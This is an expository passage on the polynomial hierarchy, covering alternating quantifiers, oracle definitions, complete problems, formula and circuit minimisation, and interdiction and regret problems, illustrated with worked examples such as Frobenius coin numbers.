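# The polynomial hierarchy and claims with alternating quantifiers

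## From one certificate to challenge and response

The polynomial hierarchy classifies computational problems by the logical form of the claims behind their yes answers. The simplest claims are that some object exists, such as a timetable without clashes, and a computer can check the object quickly once someone has found it. Other claims combine "there is" with "for every", for example, that every attack on a network has a defence, or that one design passes every test. Each further switch between the two phrases moves a claim up a level. Albert Meyer and his student Larry Stockmeyer introduced the classification at MIT in 1972. It is now a standard tool of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need.

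### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions about an input x, which is a string of bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that such algorithms solve, and it formalizes the idea of a problem that can be solved quickly.

The usual example of a problem that seems to lie beyond P is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a Boolean formula, which combines variables with the values 0 (false) and 1 (true) by means of AND, OR and NOT. The question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Take

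(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y).

The assignment x = 0, y = 1 makes it true, and anyone who doubts this can put in the two values and see. The pair of values is a certificate: a string of polynomial length that lets a fast checker confirm a yes answer. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates. In symbols, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that the answer for x is yes exactly when

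∃u V(x, u) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is" and u ranges over strings whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of x.

Adding two more clauses, (x OR NOT y) and (NOT x OR y), makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four clauses rules out a different one of the four assignments. The obvious way to confirm this is to check every assignment, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ of them. Nobody has found a kind of evidence for unsatisfiability that is short for every formula. A single satisfying assignment, however, is enough to show that a formula is satisfiable. Unsatisfiability is therefore a problem whose "no" answers have certificates, and coNP is the class of all such problems. Their "yes" answers have the form ∀u V(x, u) = 1, where ∀ means "for every". *Notes for Lecture 7* (Trevisan, 2002) describes NP problems as "does there exist" questions and coNP problems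 as "is it true for all" questions.

Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP, because a fast algorithm can decide it without a certificate. The P versus NP question, whether NP contains any problem outside P, is still open as of December 2026. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is larger than P and that NP and coNP differ.

### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

The two-clause formula above is true exactly when x differs from y. Satisfiability puts both variables under "there is". Putting one of them under "for every" gives two claims that use the same words in a different order:

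- For every x there is a y such that x differs from y. This is true: answer 0 with 1, and 1 with 0.
- There is a y such that, for every x, x differs from y. This is false: whichever y someone fixes, the choice x = y defeats it.

A grid makes the difference visible.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | equal | differ |
| x = 1 | differ | equal |

Every row has a cell marked "differ", but no column has "differ" in every cell. A similar grid can represent any claim about a challenge x and a response y, with a row for each x, a column for each y, and a cell counted as good when y answers x. "For every x there is a y" is true when every row has a good cell, while "there is one y for every x" is true when some column has only good cells. The second claim implies the first, because such a column gives every row a good cell. The grid above shows that the first does not imply the second.

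To prove that every challenge has a response, one can write down the response function, which assigns a valid response to each challenge. Here it is y = NOT x. But if challenges are strings of n bits, a table of the response function has 2ⁿ entries. For n = 300 that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A certificate must have polynomial length, so the table is too long to be one. This is what complexity theorists mean when they write that a "for every, there exists" claim has no obvious certificate.

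The word "obvious" matters, because some tables compress. Take coins worth 5 and 6, an example in Rothvoss (2026), *A note on the Σ_2^P-completeness of the Frobenius number*. The largest amount that these coins cannot pay exactly is 19, so for every amount from 20 upwards there is a way to pay it. There are infinitely many challenges, yet five responses are enough:

- 20 = 5 + 5 + 5 + 5
- 21 = 5 + 5 + 5 + 6
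- 22 = 5 + 5 + 6 + 6
- 23 = 5 + 6 + 6 + 6
- 24 = 6 + 6 + 6 + 6

Adding fives gives every larger amount. With other coins, the same method needs as many lines as the value of the smallest coin. If that value has a hundred digits, the input still fits on a page, but the list of responses has at least 10⁹⁹ lines.

A short program that supposedly computes a valid response to every challenge would not settle the claim by itself either. Testing it on one challenge is quick, but confirming that it never fails is a "for every" question over 2ⁿ challenges, the kind that seemed to lack certificates in the case of unsatisfiability.

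Claims with the opposite order, in which one choice has to survive every challenge, have a different problem: the choice is short, but verifying it can take long. For the coins, the claim could be that some amount of at least 15 is impossible to pay. The number 19 is such an amount, but to confirm this the checker has to exclude every combination of coins. With fives and sixes this is easy, because taking away no, one, two or three sixes leaves 19, 13, 7 or 1, none of which is a multiple of 5. With many denominations, the number of combinations grows exponentially.

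### The levels of the hierarchy

The general definition allows any fixed number k of alternating blocks. A problem is in the class Σₖ if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that the answer for x is yes exactly when

∃u₁ ∀u₂ ∃u₃ … V(x, u₁, …, uₖ) = 1,

where there are k quantifiers, they alternate, and each uᵢ ranges over strings of length polynomial in the length of x. The class Πₖ has the same definition with ∀ in front:

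∀u₁ ∃u₂ ∀u₃ … V(x, u₁, …, uₖ) = 1.

Σ₁ is NP and Π₁ is coNP. Σ₂ claims have the form "one choice survives every challenge", and Π₂ claims have the form "every challenge has a response". The polynomial hierarchy (PH) is the union of all the classes Σₖ and Πₖ. Each problem has a fixed k that does not grow with the input.

Negation turns each quantifier into the other. For example, the negation of "every amount from m upwards equals the total of some combination of coins" is "some amount of at least m differs from the total of every combination of coins". In general, the yes instances of a Πₖ problem are the no instances of a Σₖ problem. At the first level, this is the relation between coNP and NP.

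"Every amount from m upwards" ranges over infinitely many numbers with no limit on their length, so the claim does not meet the length condition as it stands. Rothvoss solves this with a theorem of Issai Schur. If the coins have no common factor and all are worth at least 2, they can pay every amount from (a − 1)(b − 1) upwards, where a is the smallest denomination and b the largest. For 5 and 6 this gives 4 × 5 = 20, which happens to be exact. Only amounts below that bound need checking, and they have no more digits than the two denominations together.

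Each level also lies inside the next. As Wu points out in *Alternations and Polynomial Hierarchy*, adding a dummy quantifier to a claim does not change its truth, because the checker can ignore the extra string. Adding one at the end places NP inside Σ₂, and adding one at the front places NP inside Π₂. In the same way, everything in Σₖ or Πₖ lies in both Σₖ₊₁ and Πₖ₊₁.

The wording of a claim can make its level look higher than it is. Arora and Barak (2007) give an example in *Computational Complexity* about independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no link between any two of them. The problem is to decide whether the largest independent set has exactly k points. The answer is yes if there is an independent set S of size k and every set T of more than k points contains a link. Both quantifiers occur, but T does not depend on S, so the quantifiers can go in either order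 and the problem is in both Σ₂ and Π₂. It combines one NP question with one coNP question. The step up to the second level comes from dependence, where either the right response changes with the challenge or a choice must be tested against challenges aimed at it.

### The same classes, defined by oracles

The hierarchy was first formulated differently, in terms of subroutines. The title and main theorem of Meyer and Stockmeyer's 1972 paper concern regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The hierarchy appears only in the second half, according to *Favorite Theorems* (2005) on the blog Computational Complexity. According to Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005), the two were trying to classify the Boolean formulas that have no shorter equivalent. Neither that problem nor its complement appeared to be in NP. But an NP-style search could solve it using a subroutine that decides whether two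 formulas are equivalent, and this suggested a series of classes, each using the one below as a subroutine.

Such a subroutine is now called an oracle, an imagined device that answers a fixed kind of question in one step. The machine that consults it may be nondeterministic, meaning that it can guess, and it answers yes if at least one sequence of guesses leads it to accept. Without an oracle, nondeterministic machines solve exactly the problems in NP in polynomial time, and the guesses are the certificate. In the oracle definition, Σ₁ is NP, and Σₖ₊₁ is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine solves in polynomial time with an oracle for Σₖ, so Σ₂ is NP with an NP oracle. A SAT oracle is enough for Σ₂, because Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every NP question can be translated into a satisfiability question in polynomial time.

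It takes an argument in each direction to show that this Σ₂ is the same class as the one with quantifiers.

To check a claim of the form ∃u ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1, the machine guesses u and then queries the oracle on whether there is a challenge v that defeats it, meaning V(x, u, v) = 0. The oracle can answer because this is a "there is" question with a fast checker. The machine accepts if the answer is no, so some guess leads to acceptance exactly when the claim is true, and a single query is enough.

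The other direction starts from a guessing machine M that puts many queries to a SAT oracle, perhaps choosing later queries in light of earlier answers. As Pass and Sivakumar (2009) explain in *Lecture 5*, a certificate that lists all the guesses, queries and answers in a run may contain false answers, and a fast checker cannot solve SAT to find out. If such a certificate were enough, every problem that such a machine solves would be in NP, and so NP would equal coNP.

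The repair treats the two kinds of answer separately. Where the recorded answer is yes, the certificate also includes an assignment that satisfies the queried formula, and the checker tries it. Where the recorded answer is no, every assignment to that formula has to fail, and this condition goes into a "for every" block. The result is a claim of this form:

The machine M, which can query a satisfiability oracle, accepts an input exactly when there exist (∃) guesses, oracle answers, and an assignment for each formula answered yes such that, for all (∀) assignments to the formulas answered no, three conditions hold: M accepts on the run given by those guesses and answers, each assignment for a yes answer satisfies its formula, and no assignment for a no answer satisfies its formula.

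Everything after the quantifiers is quick to check, so the problem is in Σ₂. Later queries can depend on earlier answers, because the run is given in full and the checker can recompute each query from the answers before it. For the independent-set problem, a machine could ask the oracle "is there an independent set of size k?" and "is there a larger one?", and accept if the first answer is yes and the second is no. The set S certifies the yes answer, and the no answer becomes the condition that no larger set T is independent.

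Trevisan's version of the proof adds that one query is enough at this level, however many the original machine used. The machine can guess satisfying assignments for all the yes answers by itself, then join the remaining formulas with OR and use its one query to check whether the combined formula is satisfiable. It accepts if the answer is no. For higher k, the proof repeats the same steps with more blocks.

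Two journal papers followed the conference paper four years later. Stockmeyer's *The polynomial-time hierarchy* (1976) developed the analogy with Stephen Kleene's arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts claims about the natural numbers by their alternating quantifiers and sets no limit on running time. Wrathall's *Complete sets and the polynomial-time hierarchy* (1976) characterised the classes by quantifiers over strings of polynomial length, the form that textbooks now tend to put first.

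### Quantified formulas as the hardest problems of each level

Each level of the hierarchy has complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time without changing the yes-or-no answer. A fast algorithm for a complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. SAT, for example, is complete for NP.

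The higher levels have complete problems based on quantified Boolean formulas, or QBFs, in which each variable has a quantifier, either ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). The two claims about x and y above are QBFs with two blocks of one variable each. Deciding whether a QBF with k alternating blocks is true is complete for Σₖ if the first block is ∃, and complete for Πₖ if it is ∀.

For a problem in Σₖ and an input x, the translation turns each of the strings u₁ to uₖ into a block of variables, one variable per bit. It must also express "V accepts" as a formula. Because V runs in polynomial time, the record of its run has polynomial length, and a Boolean formula of polynomial size can test, step by step, whether a proposed record w is correct. The bits of w join the last block. If that block is ∃, the condition is that w is a correct record that ends in acceptance. If it is ∀, the condition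 is that if w is a correct record, then it ends in acceptance. The number of blocks stays at k in both cases.

Meyer and Stockmeyer described these problems in 1972 under the name Bₖ. Fortnow quotes them as writing, "We do not claim that the languages Bₖ are natural problems." They hoped that the Bₖ would be an intermediate step towards natural ones, as SAT had been for NP. The Bₖ did play that role, although natural complete problems for the second and third levels only began to appear in numbers in the 1990s.

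If a complete problem for Π₂ had certificates, the translation would carry them over to every problem in Π₂, and the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all its levels from some point on would be equal. A completeness proof is therefore strong evidence that the problem has no certificates, exactly as strong as the belief that the hierarchy does not collapse.

### Between NP and PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains the whole hierarchy. To evaluate ∃u₁ ∀u₂ ∃u₃ V(x, u₁, u₂, u₃) = 1, an algorithm can use nested loops over all values of u₁, u₂ and u₃. A loop for ∃ succeeds if at least one value succeeds, and a loop for ∀ succeeds only if every value does. The algorithm only has to store its current place in each loop, and it can reuse the same memory for each run of V. If each string has 100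 bits, the loops take up 300 bits of memory and may need 2³⁰⁰ runs of V.

The memory stays polynomial even if the number of blocks grows with the length of the formula, and at that point the problem leaves the known territory of PH. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that the truth of QBFs with no limit on the number of blocks is complete for PSPACE. This is the natural home of games, where the number of moves grows with the board, and of the alternating machines that theorists use to analyse them. The order of the classes is

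P ⊆ NP ⊆ Σ₂ ⊆ Σ₃ ⊆ … ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If PH were equal to PSPACE, unlimited QBF would sit at some fixed level k and the hierarchy would collapse to that level.

### What nobody has proved

Logicians have proved that each level of Kleene's arithmetical hierarchy contains problems that the level below lacks, but nobody has proved that any two levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make every level equal to P. Lance Fortnow now ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). He firmly believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

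In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is satisfiability for formulas whose clauses join three variables or their negations. The new algorithm reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to a multiple of n log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. The running time is still far above any polynomial. Arora and Barak had written that SAT was widely believed to need exponential, or at least more than polynomial, time. Only the weaker claim, that it needs more than polynomial time, is still tenable. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm gives no improvement for many other NP problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest tour, because translating them into 3-SAT creates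 too many variables.

Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, appeared in November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation and rose to 96% after these proofs. Unlike Fortnow, he does not rule out a proof within months.

These are two experts' judgements about P ≠ NP, the weakest conjecture in the family. The stronger conjecture that all levels of the hierarchy are distinct implies P ≠ NP, so nobody can consistently be more confident of it than of P ≠ NP. Every statement that a problem lies "above NP" in this hierarchy therefore rests on the well-supported conjecture that a "for every, there exists" claim goes beyond what a single certificate can establish.

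## Finding the shortest equivalent formula

Meyer and Stockmeyer arrived at the hierarchy by asking which Boolean formulas have a shorter equivalent. Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same value on every assignment, and the size of a formula is the number of places where a variable occurs in it. The yes-or-no version of the problem takes a formula F and a number s and asks whether F has an equivalent of size at most s. Take the formula

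(a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b),

which has size 6. It is false only when a and b are both 0, and the same is true of a OR b, which has size 2. Size 1 is not enough. Starting from a = b = 0, a change in either variable makes the formula true, so every equivalent has to contain both variables.

The claim behind a yes answer is

∃G ∀x G(x) = F(x),

where G ranges over formulas of size at most s and x over assignments. Only formulas shorter than F matter, because if s is at least the size of F, then F itself will do. Evaluating G and F on one assignment is quick, so the problem is in Σ₂.

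However, the short formula G is not a certificate, because a wrong G may differ from F on only one assignment. Testing equivalence is coNP-complete. A fast test would also decide unsatisfiability, since F is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to the constant 0.

This makes minimisation at least as hard as every problem in coNP, but whether the problem needs both quantifiers stayed open for more than three decades. Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, gives one reason for the delay. A translation into the minimisation problem has to turn every no instance into a formula that provably has no short equivalent, and it is hard to prove that a function needs large formulas.

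### Shortest implicants and DNF

The problem was first settled for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF is an OR of terms, and each term is an AND of literals, which are variables or their negations. The example above is a DNF with three terms. An implicant of a formula is a term that makes the formula true whenever the term is true. In the example, a AND b is an implicant, and so is a alone. An implicant is prime if removing any literal leaves a term that is no longer an implicant. A minimum DNF contains only prime implicants, so minimising a DNF involves finding short prime implicants.

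Checking that a given term is a prime implicant takes only one NP question and one coNP question, like the independent-set problem with exactly k points. The problem moves to the second level when we must also choose which literals to keep. An example is deciding, given a DNF D and a long implicant of D, whether some k of the implicant's literals already form an implicant. The answer is yes if there are k literals in the implicant such that every assignment that makes them all true also makes D true.

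Such a selection can encode the "there is" block of any Σ₂ claim. Suppose the claim is ∃u ∀v φ(u, v), where φ is a DNF and u has m bits. For each bit uᵢ, the reduction replaces uᵢ in φ with a new variable pᵢ and NOT uᵢ with a new variable qᵢ. The long implicant consists of all 2m new variables, and the question is whether some m of them are enough. Auxiliary variables and terms ensure that a selection fails if it leaves out both pᵢ and qᵢ for some i. A successful selection of m variables must therefore contain exactly one from each pair, which determines a value of u. A selection of this form succeeds exactly when its value of u makes φ true for every v.

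Chris Umans used shortest implicants as an intermediate step in his 1998 proof that minimising a DNF is Σ₂-complete. To get from implicants to the size of a DNF, one has to know how much of that size D itself takes up. For DNFs, one can fix this amount by giving each term of D a new variable and extending each term by all the new variables except its own. When one new variable is 0 and the rest are 1, only the term that variable was given to can still be true. Every equivalent DNF therefore needs a separate term for each term of D, so rewriting D cannot save space.

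### General formulas

In a general formula, AND and OR can be nested to any depth, and the smallest size of D is no longer obvious. Buchfuhrer and Umans settled this case in *The complexity of Boolean formula minimization* (2011). Garey and Johnson had listed it as an open problem in their 1979 book on NP-completeness.

Their proof starts from the implicant question in a different form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the variables available for selection. A selection of them is an implicant of D exactly when D, joined by OR with the negations of the selected variables, is true on every assignment. Each negation NOT xᵢ covers the half of all assignments in which xᵢ is 0, and the task is to cover whatever D leaves out with at most k of these halves. The problem is called succinct set cover, because a short formula describes sets with exponentially many members. The proof turns it into the formula

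D OR [z AND (NOT x₁ OR … OR NOT xₙ)],

where z is a new variable. When z is 0, the formula reduces to D, so any equivalent has to spend part of its size on D. When z is 1, the negations come in as well. If k of them are enough, the others can go, and the formula becomes shorter.

The formula so far always has a short equivalent, D OR z, because D and the n negations together cover every assignment. This is true whether or not k negations suffice, so Buchfuhrer and Umans change D to reject the assignment in which all variables are 1. When z = 1, the formula must now accept every assignment except that one, and the shortest way to do this is an OR of negated variables.

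A minimum formula might also use z in several places and mix the two parts. To prevent this, the proof replaces z by an AND of many copies. Let d be the size of the smallest formula for D, after a similar replacement has made the variables outside the selection too expensive to use. The proof takes 2d + k + n + 1 copies of z and asks for an equivalent of size at most 4d + 2k + 2n + 1. Two occurrences of every copy would already come to 4d + 2k + 2n + 2, one too many. Some copy therefore occurs only once, and the proof rearranges the formula around it until the parts separate. With d + n padding variables in the OR, a successful selection of k variables gives

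d + (2d + k + n + 1) + (d + n + k) = 4d + 2k + 2n + 1.

If no selection of k variables works, the OR needs at least one more variable, and the formula exceeds the size limit. The argument needs only a very weak lower bound on formula size, which comes from counting the variables that must occur.

The reduction still needs the value of d. It finds d by binary search, querying an oracle for the minimisation problem about different sizes of D, and then makes a final query about the full formula. This is a Turing reduction, which may query the oracle repeatedly, whereas the translations in the definition of completeness produce a single instance with the same answer. Buchfuhrer did not know how to avoid the extra queries.

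Even the weaker reduction shows that minimisation is not in NP unless the hierarchy collapses. If minimisation were in NP, a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could solve every problem in Σ₂. Reversing the algorithm's answers would solve every problem in Π₂, so Σ₂ would equal Π₂ and the hierarchy would collapse to that level. With a reduction that maps each instance to a single instance of minimisation, the same assumption would collapse the hierarchy to NP. The same proof also covers formulas with any fixed number of alternating layers of AND and OR, provided there are at least three.

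### Approximate answers, minimal formulas and circuits

Even finding a DNF close to the shortest is hard. Umans proved in 1999 that, for some constant ε > 0, it is Σ₂-hard to come within a factor N^ε of the minimum, where N is the length of the input. Unless the hierarchy collapses, even a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could not guarantee a DNF at most a thousand times too long. The same kind of bound holds for the easier-looking task of keeping as few of the given terms as possible while preserving equivalence, a common step in the heuristics that chip designers use. Those heuristics still routinely handle fairly large formulas, which is possible because the theorem concerns the worst case.

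For general formulas, the reduction does not show that approximation is hard. The shortest equivalent formulas for its yes and no instances can differ in length by a single occurrence of a variable, so an algorithm that is off by one per cent would not distinguish them.

Meyer and Stockmeyer originally asked whether a formula F is already as short as possible. Here the quantifiers are reversed, since for every shorter formula G there must be an assignment on which F and G differ. This is a Π₂ claim. The results above don't establish that the problem is Π₂-complete, because the size limit is tied to F, so a translation would have to produce formulas that are exactly minimal whenever the answer is yes. Theorists conjecture that the problem is Π₂-complete, but Buchfuhrer listed it as open in 2008, even for DNF.

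He also left open the version for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, with size measured by the number of gates. The output of one gate can feed several others, so two parts of a circuit can share gates, and the argument that D and the OR of negations each add separately to the size no longer works. The circuit problem is in Σ₂ for the same reason as the formula problem. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, in *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas*, proved that for each choice of allowed connectives, minimisation is either in P or coNP-hard, for circuits as well as formulas. In the coNP-hard cases, this leaves a gap between the lower bound of coNP and the upper bound of Σ₂.

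### When the input is the whole truth table

The level also depends on how the input describes the function. In the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP), the input is a number s and the full truth table of a function of n variables, a string of 2ⁿ bits. The question is whether a circuit of size at most s computes the function. Here, such a circuit is a certificate. As *MCSP Tutorial* explains, the checker can run it on every row and compare the results with the table in polynomial time, because the table is part of the input. The problem is therefore in NP.

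Checking every row takes about as much work whether the input is a formula or its truth table, but running time is measured against the length of the input. A formula with 30 variables may fit on one line, while its truth table has about a billion bits. Checking a billion rows is therefore slow relative to the length of the formula but fast relative to the length of the table. When the table is the input, the claim still contains "for every", but the quantifier ranges over rows that the input lists explicitly.

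For DNF the drop is exactly one level, since finding a minimum DNF from a truth table is NP-complete. William Masek showed this in the late 1970s, and Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues later gave a much simpler proof in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*. For circuits, nobody knows whether the problem is NP-complete. In a March talk, *XOR-SE in PTIME*, Jackman (2026) said this had been a major open question for at least 75 years. OpenAI's large release of AI-written proofs in October did not obviously change that, since none of the 40 groups of papers under theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has MCSP or formula minimisation in its title.

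A fast algorithm for MCSP is unlikely, because it would break much of cryptography. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits but look random to every fast algorithm. Truly random functions almost never have small circuits, since there are far fewer small circuits than truth tables. A fast algorithm that measures circuit size could therefore tell the two apart. Murray and Williams (2017) point out in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that if MCSP is in P, pseudorandom functions do not exist.

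Proving either that MCSP is NP-complete or that it is not would also resolve another open question. If P equalled NP, every problem in NP with at least one yes and one no instance would be NP-complete, so a proof that MCSP is not NP-complete would also prove P ≠ NP. A proof that it is NP-complete would, by a theorem of Murray and Williams, show that EXP ≠ ZPP. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve without error in polynomial time on average. Theorists believe that these two classes differ but have not proved it.

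Most of the evidence for completeness comes from variants of the problem. In *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard*, Ilango extended Masek's result from DNF to formulas of every fixed depth, using randomised reductions that take slightly more than polynomial time. Other proofs cover circuits with several outputs, and truth tables with blank entries that the circuit may fill in freely. The first hardness result for tables with blanks assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which has since been refuted. The hardness result still holds because a later proof, recounted in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025), established NP-hardness under randomised reductions without that assumption.

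Ilango (2023) came closer to the original problem in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*. He showed that satisfiability reduces to finding the minimum size of circuits that can consult a random function. Replacing the random function with a real cryptographic hash function gives the first known candidates for a reduction to ordinary MCSP, though nobody has proved that any of them works. Ilango considered this the strongest evidence yet that MCSP is NP-complete.

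Other results limit what such a proof could look like. Satisfiability reductions usually translate certificates as well as answers, so that a satisfying assignment can be recovered from a solution of the new problem. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, showed under cryptographic assumptions that no reduction of this kind works for the version of MCSP that only has to distinguish small circuit size from much larger size. Allender and Hirahara, in *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems*, showed that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then approximating circuit size within a factor close to the length of the truth table is neither in P nor NP-complete. This is compatible with Ilango's view, since computing circuit size exactly can be NP-complete even if estimating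 it crudely is not.

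## Attacker and defender problems on networks and numbers

In formula minimisation, one short formula must pass a test on every assignment. Interdiction problems have the same form, except that an opponent supplies the tests. An attacker removes parts of a network, and a defender then looks for a tour, a route or a tightly connected group in what remains. Planners use these models to find where a network is most vulnerable.

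### Removing every large clique

A graph consists of nodes and links between some pairs of them. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two have a link. Clique interdiction asks whether an attacker can remove at most d nodes so that no clique of size k survives:

∃B ∀C: B has at most d nodes and, if C is a clique of size k, then B and C share a node.

A graph has six nodes: a, b and c form a triangle, x is linked to a and b, y to b and c, and z to a and c. The graph's cliques of size 3 are abc, abx, bcy and acz. For k = 3 and d = 1 the answer is no, because the defender can still find a clique of size 3 after any single removal.

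| Attacker removes | Surviving clique |
|---|---|
| a | bcy |
| b | acz |
| c | abx |
| x, y or z | abc |

For d = 2 the answer is yes, since removing a and b destroys all four cliques. This is quick to check because six nodes form only 20 sets of three. But 100 nodes form about 10²⁹ sets of 50, and deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete.

Both numbers have to grow with the graph for the problem to be this hard. If k is fixed, a checker can go through all sets of k nodes, so B is a certificate and the problem is in NP. If d is fixed, a table of replies like the one above has polynomial length, so "no" answers have certificates and the problem is in coNP. Rutenburg proved in 1993 that clique interdiction is Σ₂-complete when both numbers are part of the input.

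### How removals can set bits

To prove completeness, it is enough to translate claims of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) = 0, where φ is a Boolean formula and x has m bits. The attacker should choose x, and the defender should look for a y that makes φ true. The hard part is turning removals into a choice of bits.

Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, solve this with pairs. In the simplest case of their argument, each bit xᵢ has two options, Tᵢ ("xᵢ is 1") and Fᵢ ("xᵢ is 0"), and the attacker has m removals. The defender can win in two ways:

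- use at least one option from every pair, and find a y that makes φ true for the resulting x
- use both options of a single pair.

If the attacker removes one option from each pair, the defender cannot win through an intact pair, and the remaining options fix x. If the attacker removes both options of one pair, or removes something outside the pairs, some pair stays intact and the defender wins. The attacker can therefore win exactly when there is an x for which no y makes φ true.

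A single formula can express both of the defender's ways to win, and the classical translation from satisfiability turns that formula into a graph. The graph has a node for each value of each variable and a node for each literal in each clause. Two nodes are linked unless they contradict each other or belong to the same variable or the same clause. A clique with one node per variable and one per clause corresponds to a satisfying assignment, and k is the size of such a clique.

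The attacker must be able to remove only the nodes for the options Tᵢ and Fᵢ. *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions* (Grüne and Wulf, 2025) protects every other node by replacing it with d + 1 copies that have the same neighbours but no links to one another. A clique can contain only one of the copies, so the size of the largest clique stays the same, and d removals cannot eliminate all the copies.

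### One recipe for many problems

Researchers long proved such results one problem at a time. But the argument above uses only one special fact about cliques, which is that each option reappears as its own node, so removing the node forbids the option. Berit Johannes used this idea in her 2011 thesis, and Grüne and Wulf (2023) turned it into a general framework in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*.

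The framework describes a base problem by its elements, such as nodes, links or numbers, and by the sets of elements that count as solutions. The base problem must have a translation from satisfiability that assigns each literal ℓ its own element f(ℓ), so that

{f(S) : S satisfies the formula} = {S′ ∩ f(L) : S′ is a solution},

where L is the set of all literals and an assignment S is the set of literals it makes true. Every satisfying assignment then extends to a solution, and every solution, restricted to the elements in f(L), gives a satisfying assignment. Grüne and colleagues call such a translation solution-embedding.

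Many textbook NP-completeness proofs have this property. One example is the usual translation of a formula into a vertex cover problem. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that contains at least one end of every link. The translation gives each variable two linked nodes, one for each of its literals, and each clause a triangle, with each corner linked to one of the clause's three literals. With n variables and m clauses, every cover has at least n + 2m nodes. A cover of exactly that size contains one node from each variable's pair, and these nodes give a satisfying assignment.

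Partition, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, lacks the property. Swapping the two groups in a solution gives another solution, but flipping every value in a satisfying assignment usually does not. Requiring the last number to go into the first group breaks this symmetry and gives Partition the property.

For each base problem that qualifies, the framework shows that several versions are complete:

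| Version | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | An attacker blocks elements, then a defender needs a solution without them | Σ₂ |
| Protection and interdiction | The two sides protect and block in turn, for k moves in total | Σₖ |
| Adjustable planning | A planner decides in k stages, and an adversary blocks elements between them | Σ₂ₖ₋₁ |

Two-stage planning is therefore at the third level, because the claim is that there is a first decision such that, for every disruption, there is a way to complete the plan. If the number of moves or stages is part of the input, the problems are PSPACE-complete. The proofs start from the satisfiability version of each game. A player on the new problem uses f to copy moves from the satisfiability game, so the same side wins both.

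Min-max regret is another version. Suppose a drive takes 30 to 90 minutes by motorway and 50 to 60 minutes by the back road. Regret is the extra time compared with the route that turns out to be best. The motorway can cause up to 90 − 50 = 40 minutes of regret and the back road up to 60 − 30 = 30, so the back road is the safer choice. The general claim is that there is a solution x such that, for all costs c within the given ranges and every solution y, c(x) − c(y) is at most t. This has the ∃∀ form of Σ₂.

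Since regret compares x with the best solution, a translation also has to map optimal solutions to optimal solutions. Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, stated this condition explicitly in November and called it "tight". They proved that every base problem with tight translations has a Σ₂-complete regret version, which covers over 50 problems beyond the few already settled. Grüne and Wulf had stated the regret result for all their base problems in 2023 without naming the condition, although their translations for problems with costs are tight.

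The 2023 list had 25 base problems, including knapsack, the travelling salesman problem and facility location. Interdiction, regret and two-stage versions of these gave more than 70 new complete problems. The February 2026 paper lists 26 base problems, and an accompanying website listed 54.

Good software for integer programs, which are systems of linear inequalities over whole numbers, has made many NP-complete problems manageable. The main consequence for practitioners is that a Σ₂-complete problem cannot be quickly translated into an integer program of polynomial size unless the hierarchy collapses. A solution to the integer program would be a certificate, so such a translation would put the problem in NP. This is why exact methods for regret problems use formulations of exponential size.

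The results depend on which elements the attacker may hit. In the general version, the input marks some elements as vulnerable. If every node is vulnerable, vertex cover interdiction becomes much easier. An attacker with two moves can forbid both ends of a link, which leaves no valid cover. If the attacker has at most one move, a no answer can be certified by listing, for each node, a cover that avoids it. Grüne and Wulf conclude that this version is only coNP-complete.

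### Coins of 6, 9 and 20

Computing a Frobenius number is also a contest, in which an attacker names an amount and a defender tries to pay it exactly. With coins worth 6, 9 and 20, the largest amount that defeats the defender is 43. Sixes and nines together pay every multiple of 3 from 6 upwards. Taking no, one or two twenties from 43 leaves 43, 23 or 3. The first two are not multiples of 3, and 3 is too small. The next six amounts are all payable, which is enough for the same reason as with the coins of 5 and 6:

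- 44 = 20 + 4 × 6
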